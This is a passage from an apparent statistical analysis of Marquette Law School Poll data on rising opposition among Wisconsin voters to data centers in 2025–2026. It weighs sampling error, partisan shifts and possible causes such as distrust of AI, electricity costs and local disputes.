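Running the test now wouldn't recover the missing number. Microsoft had withdrawn a week before the October survey began, and few voters could have had settled views on data centers. A clause that influenced people then might have no effect on people who have since heard a year of arguments, or it might remind them of a different dispute closer to where they live.

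### Indirect evidence about the clause

The best available clue is that the parties moved differently. Between October and February, opposition rose from 56% to 85% among Democrats but only from 53% to 55% among Republicans. If the clause had been lowering everyone's stated opposition by 15 points, removing it should have raised Republican opposition by about that much too. The clause could still have had that effect, but only if Republicans happened to warm to data centers by a similar amount over the same few months.

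If the clause instead worked mainly on Democrats, it would have had to lower their opposition by almost 30 points while leaving Republicans' nearly unchanged, and it is hard to see why news about Microsoft would do that. Smaller differences between the parties are quite possible. The party groups within a sample of 423 are also small, so this evidence counts strongly against a large effect on everyone but does little to rule out an effect of a few points.

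Opposition also kept rising after February, even though the wording stayed the same. Marquette's national surveys found an increase from 62% in January to 69% in April, according to The Center Square's *Poll*. We can't tell from later increases what a neutral question would have found in October, but they make it more believable that opinion was already moving in the same direction over the winter.

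Weaker evidence comes from the February poll, which also asked respondents how much they had heard about data center construction in the state. Those who had heard a lot probably knew that some communities were fighting the projects, yet they were only one percentage point more likely than those who had heard nothing to say that the costs were greater. The gap would probably be bigger if news of local opposition strongly affected people's answers, but the two groups surely differ in other ways that could hide an effect.

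Other features of the October questionnaire probably made little difference. The pollsters rotated the order of the two answers, so neither gained from always coming first. The preceding question asked which party in Congress was most responsible for the federal government shutdown. That might have made people think in partisan terms, but their answers about data centers hardly differed by party.

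Together, the clues suggest that the clause changed October's result by a few points at most, in either direction. The 15-point figure is best read as an approximate measure of a real shift. News stories seldom mention the difference in wording, although WisBusiness' *Marquette poll shows further drop in voters' data center views* (2026) does.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Very few of the people Marquette contacts take the survey. In October, SSRS invited 22,372 people from the voter registration list and completed interviews with 641 of them. After allowing for people who were ineligible or probably were, it calculated a response rate of 3.78%. The rate in February was 3.35%. For the online panel, the rates were 2.76% in October and 2.80% in February, counting everyone who declined to join the panel as a nonrespondent.

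Response rates this low are a reason for caution about any single result, because the margin of error doesn't cover differences between people who respond and people who don't. They matter less for measuring change. If the poll always overstated opposition by five points, the true figures would be 50% and 65%, and the rise would still be 15 points. Nonresponse can create a false trend only if the kind of person who responds changes.

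A change in who took the survey could explain the rise only if that change was large. Suppose 55% of voters in both October and February thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, and October's sample reflected this correctly. For February's sample to reach 70%, opponents would have had to be 1.9 times as likely as everyone else to take the survey. To produce the rise among Democrats, Democratic opponents would have had to be about 4.5 times as likely as other Democrats to take it.

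The change probably didn't come from people angry about data centers being especially likely to answer the poll. A petition or call-in vote about data centers would attract them, but this poll also covered a court election, the governor's race, immigration and schools, so they had little reason to expect the topic to come up.

SSRS also weighted the two samples to nearly the same targets for age, education, sex and marital status, region, party identification, and whether and how people voted in 2024. The steady party mix had already suggested that the pollsters weight by party.

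The choice of weighting targets can affect a poll's results. In *What percent of Wisconsin likely Democratic primary voters are ages 18-30?*, the polling analyst Morris (2026) compared the 18% share of young voters in Marquette's tables with a Census-based estimate that 14% of Wisconsin's voters in the 2024 general election were ages 18 to 29. He thinks Marquette's share is higher because the poll is weighted to all registered voters, and he argues that pollsters should publish tests of how much such choices affect their results.

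That could matter in a close primary, but it can't matter for the data center trend. If young voters were 20 points more opposed than everyone else, a sample with four percentage points too many of them would overstate opposition by less than one point. Using the same target in October and February would cancel most of that error when the two polls are compared.

The mix of contact information in the samples did change. In October, 56% of the interviews from the registration list were with people for whom SSRS had both an email address and a good phone number. In February, the share was 36%, because SSRS invited fewer such people and more whom it could reach only by email or only by phone. People who are easy to reach may differ from people who aren't, but SSRS accounted for contact information in its weights, which should correct for most of this. Even without correction, a 20-point gap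 in opinion between the two groups would have shifted the result by only about four points.

### Whether other answers moved too

If February's sample had been unusual, answers to other questions should have shifted too, but the February results from the Marquette Law School Poll show that they mostly didn't. Approval of Governor Tony Evers went from 50% to 49%, and approval of President Trump from 46% to 44%. In both months, 57% said they would be inclined to vote against a tax increase for their local schools.

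The answers that changed often moved in the president's favor. The share who said tariffs were hurting Wisconsin farmers fell from 62% to 55%, and the share who said grocery prices had gone up fell from 76% to 68%. If the sample had included too many discontented Democrats, the group whose opposition to data centers rose most, these answers would probably have moved the other way.

This check is less reassuring for the second rise, because many other answers changed between February and July. Trump's approval fell to 40%. The share of voters who thought the state was heading in the right direction fell from 46% to 36%, support for deporting immigrants in the country illegally fell from 64% to 53%, and satisfaction with local public schools fell from 64% to 55%. Unhappy people may have been overrepresented in July's sample in a way that weighting could not fully correct.

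It seems more likely that voters really had become unhappier. The war with Iran began days after the February survey, and in the August results from the Marquette Law School Poll, 81% said gasoline prices had gone up over the previous six months, compared with 18% in February. Evers's approval was slightly higher in July than in February, so the July sample wasn't more negative about everything. Still, the second rise in opposition came as voters were becoming more negative about several things at once, unlike the first, when most of their other answers held steady.

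## Finding which voters moved

The gap in opposition between Democrats and Republicans grew from 3 points to 30 over the winter. The table shows the percentage of each group who said that costs outweigh benefits. The figures through August come from the Marquette Law School Poll's August release, and the last row comes from its September survey.

| Survey | Republican | Independent | Democrat | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
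|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 53% | 55% | 56% | 3 |
| February 2026 | 55% | 76% | 85% | 30 |
| March 2026 | 62% | 69% | 77% | 15 |
| July 2026 | 67% | 71% | 88% | 21 |
| August 2026 | 64% | 80% | 94% | 30 |
| September 2026 | 57% | 83% | 90% | 33 |

Over the winter, opposition rose 29 points among Democrats, 21 among independents and only 2 among Republicans. Republican opposition rose later, to 62% in March and 67% in July, then fell to 57% by September, close to its February level.

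A majority of every group opposed data centers in every survey, so the parties now differ mainly in how large that majority is.

### How much of the rise each party supplied

A big swing in a small group may barely change the statewide figure. Each group's contribution is its change multiplied by its share of voters. The Marquette Law School Poll's full results for February list 373 Republicans, 105 independents and 340 Democrats, or shares of 45.6%, 12.8% and 41.6%. The same shares can be used for the other surveys because the party mix hardly varies. The 29-point rise among Democrats therefore contributed about 12 points (0.416 × 29) to the statewide rise over the winter.

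| Period | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Total | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to February | +0.9 | +2.7 | +12.1 | +15.7 | +15 |
| February to July | +5.5 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +6.1 | +6 |
| July to September | −4.6 | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.2 | −2 |
| October to September | +1.8 | +3.6 | +14.1 | +19.5 | +19 |

The totals differ slightly from the published changes because of rounding.

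Democrats accounted for about 77% of the winter rise, independents for 17% and Republicans for 6%. Independents shifted almost as much as Democrats, but there are fewer than a third as many independents.

From October to March, Democrats contributed 8.7 points to the rise, Republicans 4.1 and independents 1.8. The common summary, which credits Republicans and independents with the rise, doesn't fit even this comparison, the one most favorable to it.

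The source of the second rise is less clear because it depends on which months are compared. Republicans account for nearly all of the increase from February to July. From March to July, however, Democrats contributed 4.6 points and Republicans 2.3, because Democratic opposition was unusually low in March. Comparing the average of February and March with the average of July, August and September reduces the effect of any one survey. By that measure, Democrats contributed 4.0 points, Republicans 1.9 and independents 0.7.

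Democrats can't add much more to statewide opposition. If every Democrat had been an opponent in September, the statewide share would have been about 78% instead of 74%. Any rise well beyond 78% has to come from Republicans and independents.

By the same arithmetic, the opponents came from both parties. In October, 44% of them were Republicans and 43% were Democrats. By September, about half were Democrats and 35% were still Republicans.

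### Margins of error for each party

The party figures are much less precise than the statewide ones. With February's design effect of 1.57, the margin of error for that month's 105 independents is 98 × √(1.57 ÷ 105), or 12 points. The same formula gives 6.4 points for February's 371 Republican primary voters, which matches the margin Marquette reported.

| Survey | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
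|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 193 (±9) | about 54 (±18) | about 176 (±10) |
| February 2026 | 373 (±6) | 105 (±12) | 340 (±7) |
| March 2026 | about 388 (±7) | about 109 (±12) | about 354 (±7) |
| July 2026 | 382 (±7) | 107 (±13) | 348 (±7) |
| August 2026 | about 203 (±8) | about 56 (±16) | about 186 (±9) |

July's counts come from Marquette Law School (2026). October's and March's are estimates based on the usual party mix and the number of people who were asked the question. For August, Marquette Law School's tables show 57 independents in one random half of the sample and 55 in the other, so the margin of error for independents is about the same whichever half was asked the data center question. If September's question went to a full sample, its margins of error were close to March's.

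The October figure for independents, 55% opposed, is the weakest part of the data because it came from only about 54 people. The true share could have been anywhere from 37% to 73%, so the poll can't show whether most independents favored or opposed data centers that month.

### Which swings could be chance

The margins in the table are for results near 50%. In August, 94% of Democrats were opponents, and the margin for that result is only about 4 points. The next table adjusts the margins for this, using the same method as the statewide tests. Each cell gives the change in points, followed by its 95% range. The September rows assume a full sample.

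| Comparison | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to February | +2 (−9 to +13) | +21 (0 to +42) | +29 (+18 to +40) |
| February to March | +7 (−2 to +16) | −7 (−22 to +8) | −8 (−15 to −1) |
| March to July | +5 (−4 to +14) | +2 (−14 to +18) | +11 (+4 to +18) |
| February to July | +12 (+3 to +21) | −5 (−20 to +10) | +3 (−4 to +10) |
| July to September | −10 (−19 to −1) | +12 (−3 to +27) | +2 (−4 to +8) |
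| October to September | +4 (−7 to +15) | +28 (+8 to +48) | +34 (+23 to +45) |

The winter rise in opposition among Democrats is about five standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. The rise among independents is barely statistically significant. Marquette's February release reported that it had "surged" by 21 points, but the true increase could have been anywhere from almost nothing to twice that. The evidence that independents had moved was stronger by September.

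The Republicans' 2-point rise over the winter could easily be due to chance, but a true rise of 10 points would also fit the data. The poll shows much more clearly that Republicans moved less than Democrats did. The two parties' changes differed by 27 points, with a range of about 11 to 43.

There is less evidence that independents moved more than Republicans over the winter. The difference between their shifts was 19 points, with a margin of error of about 23. By February, though, independents were clearly more opposed than Republicans, by 21 points with a margin of error of 12.

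The later Republican rise and fall are harder to judge. Each is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but both comparisons use July, the highest of the six Republican results, which makes both changes look bigger. A fairer test uses all six surveys. If Republican opposition had stayed at 60% throughout, results as spread out as these would occur about 4% of the time. So Republican opposition probably rose for a while and then fell, but the evidence isn't strong. If September's question went to only half the sample, the evidence is weaker still.

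With 18 comparisons in the table, about one would look significant by chance even if nobody's opinion had changed. The Democrats' dip in March may well be such a result. Democrats' figures did show "more variability" than Republicans', as WisBusiness wrote, but an unusually high February sample and an unusually low March one could account for much of the difference.

The same caution applies to month-to-month changes reported in the poll's releases. In August, Marquette said that opposition had increased since July among independents and Democrats. The independents' 9-point increase had a margin of error of about 17 points, and the Democrats' 6-point increase had a margin of just over 6, so neither was statistically significant by the usual standard.

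### Net change and individual change

Each survey interviews different people, so these figures don't show how many individuals changed their minds. But they set limits on that number if we ignore sampling error and assume that the same people called themselves Democrats in October and February.

The share of Democrats who said the costs of data centers were greater than the benefits rose from 56% in October to 85% in February. At least 29% of Democrats must therefore have switched to that view. At most 44% could have, since that is everyone who didn't hold it in October, but then 15% of Democrats would also have had to abandon it for the February total to be 85%.

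The limits are much looser for Republicans. Anywhere from 2% to 47% of them could have become opponents, which means many may have changed their minds even though the group's total hardly moved.

People can also change parties. Suppose data center opponents making up 2% of all voters started calling themselves Democrats instead of Republicans, while supporters making up another 2% did the reverse. Opposition would rise by almost 5 points among Democrats and fall by more than 4 among Republicans, although nobody had changed their mind about data centers. The pollsters' weighting wouldn't reveal the exchange, because both parties would stay the same size.

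The independents' figure is especially sensitive to this because the group is small. If opponents making up 1% of all voters moved from the Republicans to the independents, and as many supporters moved the other way, opposition among independents would rise by about 8 points.

Exchanges like these can widen the gap between the parties, but they can't raise the statewide total. They also can't plausibly explain the rise among Democrats. To produce all 29 points, Democrats would have had to swap about 12% of the state's voters with the other groups in four months. If all of those swaps had been with Republicans, Republican opposition would have fallen by about 26 points, but it rose slightly.

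A smaller amount of switching could still have affected the Republican figures. Some Republicans who turned against data centers may have stopped identifying with the party because they were unhappy with it for other reasons, which would lower the measured opposition among Republicans. But many unhappy Republicans clearly still identified with the party, since disapproval of President Trump among people who called themselves Republicans rose from 9% to 17% between February and July.

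To tell whether voters changed their minds about data centers or changed parties, the pollsters would have to interview the same people twice and group them by the party they named the first time.

### Differences between regions

In February, the Marquette Law School Poll found majority opposition in all five regions of the state. The table adds July's results and the February margins of error, calculated the same way as the party margins.

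| Region | February respondents | February opposition | February margin (points) | July opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee city | 66 | 80% | 15 | 72% |
| Rest of Milwaukee area | 253 | 62% | 8 | 69% |
| Madison area | 151 | 75% | 10 | 87% |
| Green Bay/Appleton area | 163 | 67% | 10 | 76% |
| Rest of state | 185 | 75% | 9 | 77% |

In both months, opposition was lowest in the Milwaukee area outside the city, which includes Mount Pleasant and Port Washington, where the two largest campuses are being built. That is a little surprising, since more people there had heard a lot about data center construction (27% in February, compared with 10% in the rest of the state).

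Party doesn't seem to explain the difference. In February, President Trump's approval was 48% in the Milwaukee area outside the city and 50% in the rest of the state, yet opposition to data centers was 13 points lower in the Milwaukee area. That gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but it is one of ten possible comparisons between regions, and it had shrunk to 8 points by July.

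These results provide very little information about the campuses' neighbors, because the region covers several counties and most of the 253 people interviewed there probably live far from either site.

The figure fell between February and July only in the city of Milwaukee, but each survey included about 60 city residents, so the 8-point drop could easily be chance. The Madison area's 12-point rise is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

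The regional figures can't be used to tell where the winter rise took place. October's half-sample would have included only about 34 people from the city of Milwaukee, giving a margin of error of more than 20 points.

### Age, sex, education and income

Breakdowns by other characteristics show who was opposed after the winter rise and how opinion changed in the spring.

| Group | February | July |
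|---|---|---|
| Men | 64% | 69% |
| Women | 75% | 82% |
| Ages 18–29 | 79% | 91% |
| Ages 30–44 | 73% | 81% |
| Ages 45–59 | 71% | 76% |
| Ages 60 and over | 63% | 67% |
| High school diploma | 71% | 79% |
| Some college | 67% | 67% |
| Associate degree | 67% | 73% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 72% | 79% |
| Lowest income group | 76% | 82% |
| Middle income group | 69% | 80% |
| Highest income group | 68% | 68% |

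Age makes the most difference. Voters under 30 were 16 points more opposed than those 60 and over in February and 24 points more opposed in July, and both gaps are too large to be chance. Opposition fell steadily with age in both surveys, which makes the pattern more believable. But only about 130 people under 30 took part in each survey, so it isn't clear that the gap grew.

Women were more opposed than men by 11 points in February and 13 in July. Party probably explains part of this gap. In February, 54% of men but only 36% of women approved of President Trump's performance. Young voters were also less likely than older ones to approve of him. The published tables break down opinion by one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how much of the age or sex difference would remain among voters of the same party.

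Opinion varied little by education. People with a high school diploma and people with a bachelor's degree gave nearly identical answers, and those in between were slightly less opposed.

The two surveys used different income brackets. The lowest was under $40,000 in February and under $50,000 in July, while the highest started at $75,000 in February and $100,000 in July. Changes by income between the two months are therefore not reliable, but voters in the highest bracket were the least opposed both times. In July the gap between the top and bottom brackets was 14 points, too large to attribute to chance.

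During the spring, opposition rose most among voters who call themselves conservative, from 52% to 67%, a change with a margin of error of about 12 points. It stayed at 74% among moderates and barely changed among the very conservative (61% to 62%). It also rose among liberals (83% to 89%) and the very liberal (94% to 97%). This fits the party results, in which Republicans accounted for most of the increase between February and July.

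Opposition appears to have risen more among people who lean Republican (by 19 points) than among those who call themselves Republicans (by 10). But each survey included only about 80 leaners, too few to establish a difference.

Results for groups this small can easily mislead. Opposition among union members fell from 83% in February to 62% in July, but those figures come from 55 and 51 people. A drop of that size could be due to chance, so it may not reflect a real change in opinion, even though the construction jobs on the new campuses would be a plausible reason for one.

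## Working out why opinion moved

The Marquette Law School Poll asked voters for their reasons in February 2026, after most of the rise had happened. The table gives the share of all voters who picked each cost or benefit as one of the two most important.

| Cost | Chose it | Benefit | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High water use strains local supplies | 52% | Jobs for technical workers and others | 44% |
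| AI is not something we should develop | 45% | Tax revenue for local communities | 35% |
| Higher electricity costs for everyone else | 35% | Construction jobs | 25% |
| New power plants | 31% | A new industry in the state | 21% |
| Loss of farmland or rural land | 20% | US leadership in AI | 18% |

Voters found it easier to name costs than benefits. Only 4% saw no costs, while 22% saw no benefits. Another 8% named one benefit and said there were no others, judging by the full February results of the Marquette Law School Poll. AI was on both the cost and benefit lists, and more than twice as many people chose it as a cost.

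The ranking depends partly on how the pollsters divided the subject. They offered one option for water but two for electricity (prices and power plants). The share of voters who chose at least one electricity option could be anywhere from 35%, if everyone who chose power plants also chose prices, to 66%, well ahead of water, if nobody chose both. The published totals don't show the true figure, so they don't establish that voters worry more about water than about electricity.

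A national survey suggests the opposite order. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 65% of US adults opposed an AI data center in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* reports that 72% cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The figures total far more than 100%, so people could evidently give several reasons, and electricity was a single option.

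Marquette's AI option is also unusually drastic. It was the only drawback on the list related to AI, so people who only worried about their jobs or wanted more regulation had no other way to express that concern. The 45% who chose it probably include many who wouldn't want to stop AI development. The list also left out noise, tax breaks and secrecy, although secrecy was the main complaint of the protesters in Beaver Dam.

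The bigger limitation is that the pollsters asked for reasons only once. If 52% would also have chosen water from the same list in October, concern about water could explain why many people opposed data centers but not why more did by February. People also can't always identify what changed their minds. Someone who turned against data centers because a trusted politician did might sincerely pick water from a list.

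### Comparing the worries with the projects

Water was the drawback respondents chose most often, and it is the one the projects' supporters dispute most strongly. The October 2025 newsletter *Lake Michigan not imperiled by water needs* argued that the campuses in Mount Pleasant and Port Washington threaten neither the lake nor local water systems. The companies' and cities' figures support this for water used on site. Microsoft forecasts that its finished campus will use an average of about 23,000 gallons a day, and Port Washington expects its campus to use 22,000 on a peak day.

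Critics also count the water used at power plants. In Clean Wisconsin's example, powering the Port Washington campus from a gas plant would mean withdrawing more than 900 times as much water as the campus itself uses on a peak day. That is a fair objection to claims about total water use, but Marquette's option was about strain on *local* water, and a power plant may draw from a different source many miles away. The developers seem to have the better argument about local water, at least at these two sites.

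Figures may not settle the matter for opponents, though. The newsletter quotes one opponent at a Caledonia hearing who said, "they want our land, they want our water", and added that the company was "in it for profit only". This person objected to who would benefit as well as to how much water the site would use.

The concern about power plants has more support in the developers' own plans. Vantage conceded that new generation is needed when it agreed to pay for new wind, solar and battery projects. The developers say that they, rather than other customers, will pay for it. Critics doubt that such promises will cover all the costs, and whether they do depends on the rates regulators set.

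The benefits voters chose don't closely match the projects either. More people chose technical jobs than construction jobs, although building the campuses employs several times as many people as running them will. The three largest campuses would have roughly 1,900 permanent jobs in total. Voters may have given permanent jobs more weight because they last, or many may not have known the job numbers.

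### What an explanation has to account for

Most of the rise came over the winter and from Democrats, while Republicans hardly moved until the spring. A good explanation therefore needs a cause that changed, or began to matter more, between late October and mid-February and that affected Democrats far more than Republicans.

### Distrust of AI

People who dislike AI have reason to dislike the data centers that run it. If this explains the rise in opposition, people wary of AI should be more opposed to data centers than others are, and either their number or their opposition should have grown over the winter.

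There is strong evidence that voters who think AI is moving too quickly are more opposed to data centers. In February, 73% of voters said AI was moving too quickly, and 79% of them thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, compared with 45% of those who said AI was moving at the right pace or too slowly. This 34-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 9 points, is one of the clearest differences in the survey and slightly larger than the gap between the parties.

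The gap remained in March, when the Marquette Law School Poll found 79% opposition among people who said AI was moving too quickly and 49% among those who thought the pace was about right. In March, no list of costs came just before the data center question to remind people of AI, so the link doesn't depend on that prompt.

Marquette's national survey in April asked more directly whether AI was good or bad for society. The Marquette Law School Poll's *New Marquette Law School national survey finds high approval of Iran cease-fire* (2026) reports that 70% of adults said it was bad, including 60% of those who had used an AI app in the past month and 85% of those who hadn't. Among people who thought AI was bad, 83% said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, while 62% of those who thought it was good said the benefits outweighed the costs. Franklin told Wisconsin Public Radio that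 "a really strong doubt about artificial intelligence" was one reason for the opposition. In September, majorities still thought AI would be bad for society, according to the Marquette Law School Poll.

The age pattern also fits this explanation. In Wisconsin, voters under 30 are the most opposed to data centers. Texas Scorecard reports that 81% of Gen Z respondents in the Quinnipiac survey expected AI to reduce job opportunities, a higher share than among older people.

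It is much harder to show that growing distrust of AI caused the rise. Marquette compared its March figure for the pace of AI only with February's, so there is probably no October figure. But the 34-point gap can be used to estimate how much distrust would have had to grow. If 10% of all voters moved from being comfortable with the pace to thinking it too fast, opposition would rise by about 3.4 points. For opposition to rise by 15 points, 44% of all voters would have had to make that move in four months. That would mean only 29% thought AI was moving too quickly in October, which isn't believable.

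National polling suggests a smaller change. The share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Even if distrust in Wisconsin had grown that much over the winter alone, that growth would account for only about 4 of the 15 points.

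Another possibility is that distrust of AI was already widespread in October and people only later connected it with data centers. Marquette's question doesn't mention AI, so respondents have to make the connection themselves. In October, many may have pictured a warehouse full of computers for email and online shopping. OpenAI and Oracle did not identify themselves as the users of the Port Washington campus until around the end of the October survey.

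This version requires less change in people's basic attitudes. Suppose that in October 73% of voters already thought AI was moving too quickly, and 45% of everyone else already opposed data centers. About 59% of the first group must then have been opposed to produce the statewide figure of 55%. Opposition in that group would have had to rise from 59% to 79% over the winter, which is a large but possible shift.

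A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center shows that opinion of data centers can change while opinion of AI doesn't. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of US adults opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is no significant change. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

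These results count against the idea that growing distrust of AI drove the national rise in those months, though people may still have increasingly connected data centers with a distrust they already had. The results also cover only the spring and summer, and most of Wisconsin's rise took place in the winter.

Another Annenberg finding is harder to reconcile with any explanation based on AI. People who use AI a lot are much less likely than nonusers to view its effect on the country negatively (29% versus 54%), but almost as likely to oppose data centers nearby (60% versus 64%). In Marquette's national survey, nonusers were 25 points more likely than users to call AI bad for society. If opinion of AI directly determined opinion of data centers, that difference should make nonusers about 11 points more opposed, not 4. The two surveys asked different questions, and Annenberg's was about the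 respondent's own area, where noise or traffic may matter more than AI. Still, the strong link between the two opinions in Marquette's results probably overstates how much of the opposition AI itself causes. Some people may dislike both AI and data centers because they distrust big companies or dislike rapid change.

Marquette tested one part of that idea in April with a split-sample experiment. Half the respondents got a question that began "Tech companies like Google and Meta (Facebook)", while the other half got one that mentioned only "companies". Opposition was 72% with the names and 67% without them. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 11 points, so a general dislike of big technology companies may account for some of the opposition. But naming the companies clearly didn't change answers dramatically, even though 63% of adults had an unfavorable opinion of Meta.

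### Electricity bills

If worry about bills drove the rise, the voters most concerned about electricity costs should be the most opposed, and their concern should have grown over the winter. The February survey measured how concerned people were about the cost of electricity.

| Concern about the cost of electricity | Share of voters | Costs of data centers outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 46% | 75% |
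| Somewhat concerned | 34% | 67% |
| Not too concerned | 16% | 68% |
| Not at all concerned | 3% | 52% |

Opposition was lower in each less concerned group, but the 52% among the least concerned comes from only about a dozen people, because the pollsters seem to have asked just half the sample about its concerns. Combining the three less concerned groups gives more reliable figures: opposition was 75% among the very concerned and about 67% among everyone else. That gap of 8 or 9 points is within the margin of error of about 11, so the relationship may be real but isn't firmly established.

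Even if the link between concern about electricity costs and opposition to data centers is real, it is too weak to explain much of the rise in opposition. Suppose that no voters were very concerned about these costs in October and 46% were by February. With an 8.5-point gap in opposition between very concerned voters and the rest, that change would have raised opposition by only about 4 points.

Concern about electricity costs also differed far too little by party to explain why Democrats moved so much more than Republicans. In February, 51% of Democrats were very concerned about these costs, along with 48% of independents and 41% of Republicans.

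There is no direct measure of whether this concern grew. The Marquette Law School Poll (2025) listed ten issues in October, including inflation, taxes and housing, but not electricity, and the March list also omitted it. The share of voters who were very concerned about inflation and the cost of living was nearly the same in October (69%) and February (70%), and fewer people said in February that grocery prices had gone up. General worry about prices therefore doesn't explain the winter rise, although worry about electricity bills could have grown without affecting those answers.

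Money worries fit the second rise better. In the Marquette Law School Poll, 32% of voters said in February that they were better off than a year earlier, and 30% said they were worse off. By July, only 18% said they were better off and 39% said they were worse off. People under financial pressure might well be less willing to accept a project they think will raise their bills. But many things got worse that spring, and the published results don't show whether the voters whose finances worsened were the ones who turned against data centers.

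Electricity costs may also affect opinion in a way that the concern question doesn't measure. Someone who isn't worried about their own bill can still think it unfair for a utility to charge households for a technology company's power lines. Pollsters could test this better by asking people who they expect will pay for those lines.

### Hearing more about the projects

Opposition could also have risen because people learned more about data centers. If so, the best-informed voters should be the most opposed, and those who had heard nothing about data centers should have about the same views as voters did in October.

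In February, people who had heard nothing about data center construction in Wisconsin were almost exactly as opposed as those who had heard a lot. Those who had heard a little were slightly less opposed, at 68%. The 148 people who had heard nothing were also 18 points more opposed than the whole electorate had been in October, with a margin of error of about 11 points. They may differ from other voters in ways that matter, such as age, but they hadn't heard the news about Wisconsin's projects, so it can't have influenced them.

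The question covered only construction in Wisconsin, so they could still have heard about AI, or about data centers in other states. A video about Virginia or Texas can give someone a bad impression of data centers even if they have never heard of Port Washington.

How much people had heard about data centers does seem to have affected how firmly they opposed them. Of those who had heard a lot, 42% saw no benefits in data centers, compared with 17% of everyone else, a gap far too large to be chance. If nearly everyone who saw no benefits opposed data centers, then more than half of the opponents who had heard a lot saw no benefits, compared with about a quarter of the other opponents.

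Well-informed people could oppose data centers more strongly without being more likely to oppose them. News coverage may have hardened opposition among people already leaning against data centers while reassuring others about jobs and taxes. Or people who already disliked data centers may have followed the news more closely. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because the pollsters would need to measure the same people's opinions before and after they heard more.

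### Party cues

Many voters follow politics only loosely, and on unfamiliar subjects they adopt the positions of politicians they trust or oppose the positions of politicians they dislike. Political scientists call these signals from politicians party cues. If cues caused the change in opinion, voters in the two parties should have started with similar views and moved apart as they learned where their leaders stood.

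That happened over the winter, and Franklin had half expected it. In October he told The Center Square, when discussing the lack of a party divide, that the issue was new and "candidates haven't run campaigns on that issue".

President Trump is the most obvious source of a partisan cue. He announced the Stargate program at the White House in January 2025 and ordered federal agencies that July to speed up permits for data centers. Democrats who learned of this would have had a reason to turn against data centers, while Republicans would have had a reason to keep their views.

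However, both events came before the October survey, which found Democrats and Republicans almost equally opposed. Trump's support can explain the winter change only if many Democrats learned of it, or began to care about it, after October. Their opinion of Trump can't have changed much because nearly all of them already disapproved of him.

State candidates are also an unlikely source of cues. In February, only 8% of voters had heard a lot about the governor's race, and 35% had heard nothing at all. Just 6% had heard a lot about the state Supreme Court election. Candidates' attacks on data centers later became prominent, but few voters would have noticed them by February. If cues did move Democrats over the winter, they probably came from national politicians, activists or people on social media.

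The February release gives an example of how quickly such changes can happen. In October, 92% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats favored Wisconsin's law on carrying concealed handguns. In January, Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, who was legally carrying a gun. In February, 56% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats said he had a constitutional right to have it with him while protesting against immigration agents. The pollsters wrote that this showed how "malleable" even long-held positions are when leaders contradict them.

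The example is suggestive, but the two questions are different enough that a person can consistently support concealed carry in general and oppose guns at protests. Respondents may also have been reacting to the shooting itself, or to their feelings about immigration agents, rather than to anything a politician said. If party loyalty can shift answers about guns, on which most people have had years to form a view, it could presumably shift answers about data centers more easily, but the example doesn't show that it did.

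Party cues also do not explain the change well, except among Democrats. Independents appear to have moved a long way too, although they identify with neither party and so have less reason to follow party leaders. Most Republicans already opposed data centers in February, despite the president's support. Franklin called their figures "hardly a ringing endorsement", according to CWB Radio. Republican opposition then rose 12 points by July, although following Trump should have lowered it.

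One possible explanation is that Republicans were by then getting mixed signals. WisPolitics noted that some Republican politicians in Wisconsin had begun to criticize data centers by July. Steve Cortes, a former Trump campaign adviser who runs the League of American Workers, called the loss of support for data centers in his own polling "just remarkable", according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Upends Swing State Governor's Race*. But the politicians may have turned against data centers because polls showed that their voters already had.

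The most useful missing data would show whether voters knew where their leaders stood. If Democrats who knew of Trump's support were no more opposed than Democrats who didn't, the cue explanation would be doubtful.

### News of local disputes

Wisconsin had many disputes over data centers that winter. Meta revealed its plans for Beaver Dam in November. In December, a lawsuit sought the release of the site's expected energy demand, according to a WisPolitics headline. In January, the Mount Pleasant board approved plans for up to 15 more Microsoft buildings. Each story could have made the projects seem larger, closer or more secret.

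The timing of these disputes fits the rise in opposition well, but two other findings count against them as the cause. People who had heard a lot about the projects were not clearly more opposed than people who had heard nothing, as they should have been if the disputes had driven the rise. Opposition was also lowest in the region that includes the largest sites, though it should have been highest near them.

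October's results are by television market and February's are by regions with different boundaries, so they give only a rough comparison of where opinion changed. In October, opposition was 53% in the Milwaukee market, 50% in Green Bay, 53% in the north and west, and 63% in Madison. In February, it was about 66% in the Milwaukee area as a whole, 67% around Green Bay and Appleton, and 75% both around Madison and in the rest of the state. Opposition seems to have risen everywhere, by very roughly 12 to 22 points. October's margins of error are about 10 points or more in each market, so the differences between these increases mean little, but there is no sign that the rise was concentrated around Milwaukee.

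It also isn't obvious why further disputes over farmland, secrecy and tax breaks would move Democrats so much more than Republicans. Such disputes give Republicans as much reason to object as they give Democrats. In October, when the pollsters reminded every respondent of the dispute in Caledonia, Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers.

National results also suggest that Wisconsin's disputes weren't the main cause. Opposition in Marquette's national surveys rose by 7 points between January and April, and it rose in every party group. Most of those respondents presumably didn't know about disputes in places like Beaver Dam. The disputes may still have given people in Wisconsin concrete examples of what they already disliked, and they probably mattered a great deal to the few thousand people living next to the sites.

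### How the explanations might fit together

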